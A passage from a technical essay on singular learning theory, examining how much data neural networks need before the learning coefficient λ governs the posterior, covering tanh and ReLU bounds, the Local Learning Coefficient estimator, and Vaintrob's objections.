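up to a constant. Here a is the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned, and u grows as the noise variance falls. The r² term comes from the Gaussian prior and the r⁴ term from the data. Rubin and colleagues added the r⁶ term, an extra weight decay of strength γ, without which the density would grow without limit at large r.

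At high noise, the lowest point is r = 0 and the network behaves like a kernel method. As the noise falls, a second minimum at positive r becomes as low as the one at r = 0. Some neurons then move there, like droplets forming in a vapour. Their move reduces *a*, which weakens the r⁴ term and keeps the two minima nearly equal while more neurons move.

With P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase starts at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the unlearned fraction falls from 1 to 0.7 between them. This is consistent with ρ* being unique, because a single distribution contains both kinds of neuron.

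The curves for modular addition are numerical solutions of the theory. Rubin and colleagues report that these solutions are consistent with earlier experiments by Gromov, in which trained networks had cosine-shaped weights. They compared the theory directly with Langevin sampling only in their other model, where the target is a linear function plus a cubic correction. They trained ensembles of 200 networks, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 data points.

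The measured distribution of neurons matched the theory more closely as the networks grew, and the cubic part began to appear near a noise variance of 0.18, as predicted. A kernel method would need about 500,000 data points to learn that part. The theory replaces sums over training points with averages over all inputs, so it cannot show a gap between training and test error. In a separate experiment with only 600 data points, networks with 700 neurons did show a late, sharp drop in test loss.

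### Does this count against explanations based on singularities?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob uses the modular-addition result as evidence against singularity-based explanations. He argues that the leading-order free energy is a numerical integral for each neuron and is not controlled by a basin around a singularity. He says this holds as long as n is below some exponential in the number of neurons.

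Vaintrob says that experiment confirms the modular-addition predictions, and Dmitry and Lauren call the confirmation extremely precise. They add that the theory predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking occurs. The 2023 paper does not support these statements, because its sampling tests used the cubic target and its theory of modular addition always assumes training on every pair.

The linear example supports Vaintrob's description of the leading term. That term, 0.377 nats per neuron, comes from an integral over the whole neuron distribution, and it exceeds λ log n until n is exponentially large in H. But λ is the coefficient of log n, so an irrational constant outside the log n term does not contradict the theory that predicts λ. In this example, λ(n) also approaches λ long before n is exponentially large. A non-linear network could behave differently, because if no distribution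 with finite relative entropy fits the true function exactly, the leading term per neuron keeps growing with n and contributes to the slope.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead explains grokking as a choice between basins with different learning coefficients. For a single-output network with squared activations, H below D and no redundant neurons, the local learning coefficient is the value given earlier for quadratic neurons plus (H + 1)/2 for the biases, which comes to 1,913 for D = 100 and H = 50. This account applies to large n at fixed width, while Rubin and colleagues' transition occurs when data and width grow together, so each account could be right in its own range.

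In *generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob writes that mean-field methods may fail in narrower networks, where a computation can depend on a single neuron or a small group of neurons with no redundant copies.

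## How much data does a wide network need to show its learning coefficient?

In the last section's linear example, the effective coefficient λ(n) came within 4% of λ at n = H². A network of tanh neurons can need far more data. The test case here has one input, one output and no biases,

f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h x), summed over the H hidden neurons,

and its labels are pure Gaussian noise of unit variance, so the true function is zero. With H = 128 there are 256 weights, and d/2 is 128. The learning coefficient is only 5.65. Even so, λ(n) is well below that value at a million data points, and for some input distributions it stays below until n is around 10³².

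### Why λ grows only like √H

One way to get a zero output is to set every a_h to zero, and another is to set every b_h to zero. Each fixes 128 weights, which suggests λ = 64. A mixture of the two is much cheaper, because of the Taylor series

tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …

In the network's output, the coefficient of x^k is a constant times Σ a_h b_h^k, for k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. To bring the excess loss down to about 1/n, each of these sums has to be at most about n^(−1/2). Suppose that every b_h has size n^(−t). The k-th sum then has size n^(−kt), so the high powers are small enough already. Each power with kt below ½ requires one linear condition on the a_h, which has prior probability of order n^(−(½ − kt)). The small b_h themselves have prior probability n^(−Ht). The total exponent is

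Ht + Σ (½ − kt), summed over odd k below 1/(2t).

With m conditions, the odd numbers 1 + 3 + … + (2m − 1) add up to m², so the exponent is m/2 + (H − m²)t. The exponent is smallest, about √H/2, when m is about √H. For H = 128, the best choice is t = 1/46 with 11 conditions, which gives an exponent of 5.65.

This argument only shows that λ is at most 5.65. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proved a general theorem that gives the exact value,

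λ = (H + ⌊√H⌋² + ⌊√H⌋)/(4⌊√H⌋ + 2),

where ⌊√H⌋ is the largest whole number that does not exceed √H. Four times as many neurons only double λ, to 11.3.

The exponent t = 1/46 suggests that approaching the limit takes a very large amount of data. The argument relies on the first-layer weights becoming small, but halving them takes 2⁴⁶ (about 7 × 10¹³) times as much data.

### A counting rule for other networks

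Kurumadani extends this calculation to many activations and any number of inputs, and describes the result as a shopping rule. Each power k in the activation's Taylor series offers items that cost k each. The number of these items available is the number of monomials of degree k in the inputs, times the number of outputs. The budget is the number of first-layer weights, and the number of output weights limits how many items the shopper can buy. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, in fractions if necessary, until reaching either limit. The number of items bought is an upper bound on 2λ.

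For one input, one output, 128 neurons and a zero true function, the rule gives:

| Activation | Prices | Items bought | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| tanh x | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 11.30 | 5.65 |
| x/(1 + e^(−x)), or swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 11.77 | 5.89 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 15.50 | 7.75 |

These bounds match known exact values except for swish. If the true function has D inputs and N outputs and needs H* neurons, those neurons add (D + N)H*/2 to the bound, and the rule applies to the redundant neurons. Redundant neurons can also duplicate a true neuron instead of switching off. For tanh with one input and one output, duplication gives the smaller bound only if there are at most nine redundant neurons.

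With many inputs, there are many low-degree monomials, and small first-layer weights may no longer reduce the bound on λ. A network with 100 inputs, one output and 10,000 tanh neurons requires 10,000 monomials. There are 100 linear monomials and 171,700 cubic ones, so the required monomials have degrees summing to 29,800, well below the limit of a million. The bound on λ is then 5,000, half the number of output weights, with no reduction from small first-layer weights.

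### Frozen and trained first layers

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* compares the frozen-layer network described earlier with one that trains all its weights. By Jensen's inequality, the trained network's expected free energy is never above the frozen network's average, for any n and any true distribution. For the zero function, the paper gives generalization errors of

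HN/(2n) if frozen, and at most α(D) H^(D/(D+1)) N^(1/(D+1))/n if trained,

apart from terms of order o(1/n), which shrink faster than 1/n. Here α(D) = (D/2)(2/(D − 1)!)^(1/(D+1)). The second result extends an upper bound on λ that Watanabe (2001), in *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation*, used to show that redundant neurons cost far less than their number of weights suggests.

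For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 neurons, Watanabe's figures are 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most about 13,737/n for the trained one. The second figure comes from a formula that holds only for sufficiently large H, and 10,000 neurons are too few. Under the counting rule, the total available is a million. The 10,000 linear items use 10,000 of it, and the other 990,000 cover 330,000 cubic items, so the bound on λ is 170,000. Watanabe's own bound gives the same number before the large-H simplification. Training the first layer therefore still lowers the guaranteed coefficient, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 36.

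The theorem assumes that H is much smaller than n. Its proof, however, lets n go to infinity for a given network, so the size of the o(1/n) terms can depend on H. For the frozen network, Watanabe's leading expression for the error is

(N/(2n)) Σ nν_h/(1 + nν_h),

where the ν_h are the eigenvalues of the H × H matrix of average products between hidden outputs. This equals HN/(2n) only if nν_h is large for every eigenvalue. The small eigenvalues behave like the weak directions in the earlier two-scale example.

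In the test case, these eigenvalues fall extremely fast. With inputs uniform between −1 and 1, as in Watanabe's setup, and the 128 first-layer weights spread evenly over the same interval, a direct calculation gives about 11.6, 0.004 and 0.000002 for the three largest eigenvalues. Each later one is about 2,200 times smaller than the one before. With a million data points, the frozen network's λ(n) is then about 1.3. Its asymptotic value is HN/2 = 64, but reaching it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ data points. So the o(1/n) terms are not uniform in H, and λ(n) can be far from its asymptotic value even when n is much larger than H.

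The trained network also has λ(n) of about 1.3 at this point. The data constrain only two or three directions, so the posterior on the 128 first-layer weights need not differ much from the prior. The trained network's excess free energy is about 13 nats, while λ log n is 78. Asymptotically the two networks differ by a factor of 11, but at a million data points they are nearly indistinguishable.

### Vaintrob's argument from Hermite modes

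Vaintrob warned in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that Watanabe's formula might need exponentially many samples in the worst case, though he conceded that worst cases often don't occur in practice. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), he tries to give a concrete example, using the test case with 128 neurons and standard Gaussian inputs.

Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal for Gaussian inputs. The mean squared output is then a sum of squared coefficients, one for each degree k. The even-degree coefficients are zero because tanh is odd. The others shrink at a rate that depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite, which is π/2. For a first-layer weight of 1, the squared coefficients shrink roughly like e^(−π√k), and for smaller weights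 they shrink faster.

A mode has little effect on the posterior until n times its squared coefficient is about one. That takes about 12,000 data points for degree 9 and 4 × 10¹³ for degree 99. At sample size n, only the odd degrees below (log n/π)² matter, and each adds at most about ½ to λ(n). This gives a rough upper limit,

λ(n) ≲ (log n)²/(4π²),

which is 4.8 at a million data points. Vaintrob conjectures that λ(n) really does grow like (log n)², so that the free energy grows like (log n)³, until λ(n) levels off at λ. He says that he does not know how to prove this.

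He also ran a sampling experiment on the loss for infinite data, using n as an inverse temperature that sets how tightly the samples concentrate near the minimum. The estimates of λ(n) followed a quadratic in log n, as he had conjectured. But he calls sampling at low temperature "notoriously finicky" and accepts that the measurement may be flawed.

### The correction and the reply about linear networks

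Vaintrob compared this growth with λ = 64 and concluded that the singularity becomes visible only with more data than the observable universe could hold. The value 64 is correct for a frozen first layer, but for the trained network it is only an upper bound. Watanabe and a reader both pointed out the error to him. Vaintrob agreed that he had misremembered the value and wrote a short note with a rough lower bound on λ of the same order as Watanabe's upper bound. He says the basic problem remains, because the free energy stays small until n is very large.

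The reader replied that the argument requires λ to grow with width, but the exact coefficients for matrix factorization show that it does not in wide linear networks. With one input and one output, λ is ½. In a direct calculation for 128 linear neurons, with first-layer weights between −1 and 1, λ(n) is within 1% of ½ by n = 10.

Vaintrob accepted this and added that an activation with a sparse Taylor series would also have a small λ. The counting rule gives the same result, because widely spaced powers rise faster and so fewer terms count. He still expects a similar delay for analytic activations in general, though the details depend on the activation and the data. His original post had made an exception for linear and shallow quadratic networks.

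Another suggestion was that *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* already covers the problem, since it studies how modes of the data distribution affect measurements of the loss landscape. Vaintrob liked the paper but said it describes only the geometry of the loss. He thinks a theory of the finite-n posterior must also include the many modes that are small but nonzero.

### Estimating when λ(n) reaches 5.65

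Correcting λ from 64 to 5.65 lowers the estimated onset from an impossible 6 × 10²¹ data points to about 3 million, which is an ordinary sample size. If every mode adds ½, λ(n) reaches 5.65 when about 11.3 odd modes count. These go up to degree 23, and e^(π√23) is about 3 million. Reaching 64 takes 128 odd modes, up to degree 255, and e^(π√255) is about 6 × 10²¹.

But 3 million is too low, because the estimate treats the Hermite modes as independent. All the neurons produce similar S-shaped curves, so a few well-chosen functions can reproduce their outputs better than the same number of Hermite polynomials. Zolotarev's classical bound on rational functions limits how many are needed. For Gaussian inputs and first-layer weights between −1 and 1, six are nearly enough at a million data points, where λ(n) is at most about 3.3, and λ(n) cannot reach 5.65 before n is about 10¹¹. If the weights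 can be as large as 3, the limit at a million data points rises to 4.6.

For uniform inputs, the eigenvalues given earlier lead to a much later onset. The table leaves out sampling noise and assumes a unit Gaussian prior on the readout weights and a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on the first-layer weights.

| Inputs | λ(n) at n = 10⁶ | Estimated n for λ(n) to reach 5.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | at most 3.3 | at least 10¹¹ |
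| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.3 | about 10³² |

The limit λ is 5.65 in both rows. The theorems require bounded inputs, so they apply only if the Gaussian is cut off far out in its tails. Both numbers in the last column are estimates, and the first is only a lower bound on the onset.

These calculations support a weaker form of Vaintrob's main claim. The data must resolve about √H directions, where H is the network's width, and for uniform inputs each direction multiplies the required number of data points, n, by about 2,200. The n needed to show the learning coefficient therefore grows exponentially with the square root of the width, whereas Vaintrob estimated that it grows roughly exponentially with the size of the model. With 512 neurons, n would need to be near 10⁶⁹.

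The same bound casts doubt on the (log n)² growth. If the first-layer weights stay bounded, λ(n) can grow no faster than about log n · log log n. Vaintrob's quadratic curve might come from larger first-layer weights, from a limited range of n or from sampling error.

λ and λ(n) are small for related reasons. Both depend on the weakness of the high powers of b_h x, which the learning coefficient captures in the limit of shrinking b_h. At realistic n the b_h have hardly shrunk, and the high powers are weak simply because the function is smooth. Vaintrob also doesn't claim that singularities are irrelevant here. He points out that the second-derivative matrix is exactly zero when all the weights are zero, so a purely quadratic theory would fail as well.

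The length of the delay in larger networks is uncertain. According to Vaintrob, non-smooth activations such as ReLU have modes that fall off less steeply. The delay also depends on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 neurons, the counting rule does not go beyond the cubic terms, so the very weak high powers that cause the delay in the test case might matter little.

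## Do small effective learning coefficients rescue the formula for large networks?

In a regular model 2λ equals d, so requiring n ≫ d is the same as requiring n ≫ 2λ. In a singular model the two requirements differ. The last section's tanh network has 256 weights, but 2λ is only 11.3. If Watanabe's formula needs only n ≫ 2λ, it could hold for networks with far more weights than data points.

### Why 2λ might be the right number

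The earlier linear regression with redundant weights is an exact example that supports the idea. With 10,000 weights, 1,000 data points and features built from ten variables, λ(n) was within 1% of λ = 5. For regular models, Katsevich and Spokoiny likewise bounded the error of the Gaussian approximation using an effective dimension instead of d.

A small coefficient would also explain good predictions. If λ(n) is close to λ, the expected generalization error is λ/n. A network with 100 million weights and λ = 1,000 would then have an expected error of only 0.001 nats per prediction after a million data points.

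Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, extended the argument to deep networks with ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, and prove that

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the labels given the inputs. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however many layers and neurons the fitted network has.

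The proof finds a set of good weights and measures its volume. A surplus neuron outputs zero if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs from the layer below are nonnegative. These weights can vary widely without changing the network's output, so they add nothing to the coefficient of log n. A surplus layer passes the signal on through a matrix close to the identity, and the output layer undoes the distortion. Only the weights that reproduce the true network have to be accurate to about 1/√n.

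Suppose the true network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output. It has 661 parameters, so λ_ReLU is 330.5. A fitted network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 3 million parameters. At n = 100,000, the fitted network has about 30 parameters per data point, but n is about 151 times 2λ_ReLU.

The bound is weaker when inputs are unbounded and can take either sign. No negative bias can then guarantee that a neuron in the first hidden layer outputs zero, so the weights from that layer's 980 surplus neurons to the 20 true neurons of the next layer must be close to zero. This raises λ_ReLU to 10,130.5, and λ_ReLU keeps growing with the width of the first hidden layer.

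### The constant in the ReLU bound

Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem bounds only the coefficient of log n, although they describe the free energy itself as bounded even when the network has more layers than it needs. The constant C contains the prior density on the set of good weights and that set's volume in the surplus directions, both of which can change with every added neuron. C also contains products of bounds on the weight matrices, one for each surplus layer, which can grow with depth.

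In the example, 2.9 million weights and biases enter surplus neurons in the last three hidden layers, and the proof makes them all negative. Under a prior that is symmetric about zero and treats the weights as independent, each sign contributes log 2 to the negative log prior probability, for a total of about 2 million nats. By comparison, λ_ReLU log n is 3,805 nats.

This proof can be tightened. A silent neuron outputs zero, so the signs of its outgoing weights do not matter. Only the biases and the weights from the 20 live neurons need to be negative, which adds about 43,000 nats. That is still 11 times the logarithmic term, which would overtake it only at about 10⁵⁶ data points.

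The true remainder could be much smaller, because this is an upper bound and other sets of good weights may be larger. But Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem does not show that the formula is accurate at n = 100,000. An upper bound on the free energy also does not limit how much it increases from one data point to the next, so their bound of λ_ReLU/n on the generalization error depends on that error having an asymptotic expansion.

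### Hessian rank and covering numbers

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect the local learning coefficient to two other measures of complexity. Their first theorem concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. At any local minimum of an analytic loss,

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ,

where λ is the LLC at that point. The proof chooses coordinates (u, v) in which the excess loss is ‖u‖² + R(v), with one coordinate in u for each unit of rank and R never negative. The excess loss is then at least ‖u‖², so the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks at least as fast as ε^(rank/2).

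One of their examples is a matrix factorization with three inputs, two hidden neurons and ten outputs, so 26 weights, and a true matrix of rank 1. The LLC, λ, is 10.5 at one exact solution and 7 at two others. At one of those two, the Hessian has rank 12, less than 2λ = 14, because the loss also rises in directions that have no curvature.

This theorem supports the idea that at most 2λ directions have curvature, but it doesn't imply that the remaining directions are negligible at a given n. In the earlier example K = w⁴/(w² + δ²), the rank is zero and λ is ¼, but λ(n) stays near ½ until n is close to 1/δ².

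The second theorem counts functions. Take all the weights within a distance δ of an exact solution, and regard two settings as equivalent if their losses differ by at most τ on every data point. The covering number is the number of settings needed to represent all the others. Classical bounds grow like a power d of 1/τ. For losses such as the negative log-likelihood, Muta and Imaizumi prove that it is at most

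(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ), for τ > Cδ².

L limits how fast the loss can change in the curved directions, and C limits its second-order changes in the flat ones. The proof first obtains this bound with the rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with the larger number 2λ. In the example with rank 12, this replacement makes the bound slightly weaker.

L, C and the largest allowed δ all depend on the model, and the theorem leaves open how they change with d. Even if C stays fixed, the distance δ depends on d because δ² sums the squared changes in all the weights. If each of 3 million weights moves by 0.01, then δ² is 300. To keep Cδ² small as the network grows, the typical change in each weight has to shrink like 1/√d.

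Muta and Imaizumi also bound the gap between expected and training loss near an exact solution. Their bound includes the term 96√(2λLB/n), where B is the largest possible loss, and a multiple of δ². For λ = 5 and L = B = 1, the first term falls below the largest possible loss only when n exceeds 92,160, or 9,216 times 2λ. The second term does not shrink as n grows. This result makes 2λ/n the relevant ratio, but only in a small neighbourhood and with a large constant, and it does not bound the remainder in the free energy.

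### Estimating the coefficient near a trained solution

For most networks nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* starts from a trained solution w* and draws weights from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n.

The second term keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

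To see why this works, suppose the volume of weights with excess loss K below ε scales like ε^λ. The integral of exp(−tK) over the weights is then proportional to t^(−λ), and the average excess loss under the density proportional to exp(−tK) is λ/t. Multiplying this average by t = nβ gives λ. The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's 2012 paper. At this β, n times the average loss is nL_n(w*) + λ log n, which equals the free energy to leading order.

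The calculation assumes that the power law already holds at excess losses of about λ/(nβ). If it does not, and sampling noise is small, the estimate is the effective coefficient λ(n) evaluated at the smaller sample size n/log n (about 72,000 for a million data points), under a prior centred on w*. One run of the estimator gives a single point on the curve of λ(n).

The next table shows the estimator's results for two models with 10,000 weights each, assuming perfect sampling, γ = 1 and no noise. In both models, ten directions have curvature 1. The other 9,990 have no effect in the first model and curvature 10⁻⁹ in the second. The second model is the two-scale model described earlier.

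| n | Estimate, other weights redundant | Estimate, other weights with curvature 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10⁶ | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 10⁸ | 5.0 | 32 |
| 10¹⁰ | 5.0 | 1,517 |
| 10¹² | 5.0 | 4,866 |
| Exact λ | 5 | 5,000 |

At a million data points the two estimates are almost the same, although the learning coefficients differ by a factor of 1,000.

The localising term also adds some uncertainty. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the localised free energy has an expansion of Watanabe's form, but it is still a conjecture that the coefficient in this expansion equals the LLC. If the term's strength, γ, is too large, the term overwhelms the information from the loss. If γ is too small, the samples can move into a region with lower loss and even make the estimate negative.

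### Linear networks, image models and transformers

Estimating λ for large networks requires an approximate sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of data. Deep linear networks are the main test of its accuracy because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ. The table lists the 545 runs in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The last column is n times the smallest possible number of outputs.

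| Approximate number of weights | Layer widths | n | Runs | Output values in the data, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 | 500,000 |
| 10 thousand | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 100 thousand | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 million |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 | 100 million |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 | 500 million |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 | 500 million |

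The estimates were close to the exact coefficients at every size, even when the sampler started from a solution found by gradient descent instead of from the true weights. So having more weights than data points does not by itself make the estimate inaccurate.

But these tests are easier than they appear. In the largest networks, each data point contains at least 500 output values, so the data still contain more numbers than the network has weights. The labels also have no noise. The exact value is the global λ, the smallest LLC over all solutions, while the sampler estimates the LLC at one solution. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but had no proof.

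For image models, there is no exact value to compare the estimates with. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports estimates for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, during training on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. Penalising large weights also lowered the estimate. A general fall in curvature would also lower λ(n), so these experiments don't show whether the exact λ changed.

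The sampler may also have missed weakly curved directions. It ran for 3,000 steps with a noise variance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so noise alone would move a weight by about 0.024, while γ = 1 allows movements of about 1. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, by direct calculation, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of at least 0.25 to contribute half of its full value of ½ to the estimate. With perfect sampling, a curvature of 0.0002 would be enough. In the runs on the largest linear networks, the sampler's threshold was about 0.01.

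The paper also tests whether the estimator gives consistent values on transformer language models. It cites Hoogland and colleagues, who used changes in the estimate to detect stages in the development of in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. These are also relative measurements. Furman and Lau noted in 2024 that nobody had calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network, and they consider the estimator's accuracy on such networks an open question.

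Muta and Imaizumi tried the estimator on small networks with three inputs and the smooth activation GELU, at weights that exactly represent the zero function. The number of large Hessian eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimate, with some fluctuations. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support their inequality, whose proof requires an analytic loss.

### Objections to the 2λ argument

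A small λ does not bound the remainder. Suppose a model has only ten relevant directions, each with curvature 10⁻⁹, and a unit Gaussian prior. At a million data points, n is 100,000 times 2λ, but λ(n) is only about 0.005, while λ is 5, because the data barely constrain the ten parameters. The condition n ≫ 2λ accounts for the number of directions but not for how strongly the data constrain them.

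Slight changes to the true function can also remove the singularity that makes λ small. For the 128-neuron tanh network, λ is 5.65 if the true function is exactly zero. If the true function is instead the output of a network with 128 different neurons, multiplied by any nonzero constant, however small, the model is regular at the true weights and λ is 128. When the constant is small enough, the two functions are indistinguishable with data sets of realistic size.

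Real labels probably do not come from a smaller network of the same kind. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that their inequality still holds if some smaller network is within o(1/n) of the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one fixed smaller network, the mismatch adds about n times its divergence to the bound, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats adds 10 nats at n = 100,000 and 10,000 nats at n = 10⁸. The usual theory may not apply to real data either. *The Local Learning Coefficient* says it is unclear whether relatively finite variance, one of the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, is a reasonable assumption for such data.

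Vaintrob objects that the data needed to reach λ could grow exponentially with the size of the model. The zero-function calculation supports a milder version, in which the data needed grows exponentially with the square root of the width.

### What a measured λ(n) is still good for

The objection from small perturbations concerns the limit n → ∞ and is much weaker at a fixed n. If a change to the loss alters K(w) by at most η at every w, it alters −log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw by at most nη. The simpler model's coefficient can therefore be a good approximation when n is large enough for the data to constrain the directions that matter in the simpler model, but small enough that the perturbation has little effect. Such a range of n existed in the earlier matrix example with a gap in its singular values, but not in the one with power-law singular values.

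A measured λ(n) is also useful because, under the full posterior, λ(n)/n is the expected excess log loss on the next data point. This holds whether the flat directions that make λ(n) small come from exact redundancy or weak curvature. An estimate near w* gives the expected excess loss only for that neighbourhood.

However, a measurement at one sample size gives little guidance about others. In the second model of the estimator table, someone who measured 5.4 at a million data points and assumed it stayed constant would be wrong by a factor of 280 at ten billion.

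### Sweeping the sample size

Comparing estimates of λ(n) over several orders of magnitude in n with a calculated λ shows whether λ governs a network's posterior at realistic n. If it does, the curve should be flat and match the calculated value. If the multiplicity m exceeds one, the theory predicts a curve slightly below λ, by about (m − 1)/log n.

Both requirements are necessary. In the two-scale model, λ(n) is flat near 5 between n = 100 and n = 10,000, although λ is 5,000. In the earlier regression with a wide prior, λ(n) was close to λ at n = 1,000 only because it was rising past that value.

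Sweeping the temperature on fixed data can give the wrong estimate of λ when parameters outnumber data points, though it is easier than collecting more data. If the network has one output, fits every label exactly and can vary its n predictions independently, the training loss has its own learning coefficient of n/2. At low enough temperatures, the estimate approaches n/2 regardless of the expected loss's λ. With a known teacher network, researchers can avoid this problem by generating new data for each n instead of sweeping the temperature.

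A network of quadratic neurons would be a suitable test. With 100 inputs, 50 student neurons, ten teacher neurons and fixed readouts, the earlier formula gives λ = 1,377.5, while d/2 is 2,500. A flat curve near 1,377.5 would show that the redundant neurons contribute as the theory predicts.

Furman and Lau varied n from 100 to 100,000 for a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. SGLD and a slower sampler that uses all the data at each step gave nearly identical estimates of λ throughout. However, there was no exact λ to check these estimates against, and the fitted network had no surplus neurons because the true network was just as wide. Chen and colleagues estimated a related quantity, the learning capacity, from test losses and found that it rose with n.

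Vaintrob's 2026 experiment on the zero function comes closer to the test, because he varied the temperature and the exact coefficient is known. He found a quadratic curve, not a flat one, but he has doubts about the sampling, so the result is suggestive at best. Muta and Imaizumi's 2026 estimates use a single temperature, so they cannot show whether the curve is flat.

Until someone calculates λ for image models and transformers, only half of the test is possible for them. A steadily rising curve would rule out a constant coefficient over that range of n. A flat curve would be harder to interpret, because the true λ could still be much larger, as it is in the two-scale model.
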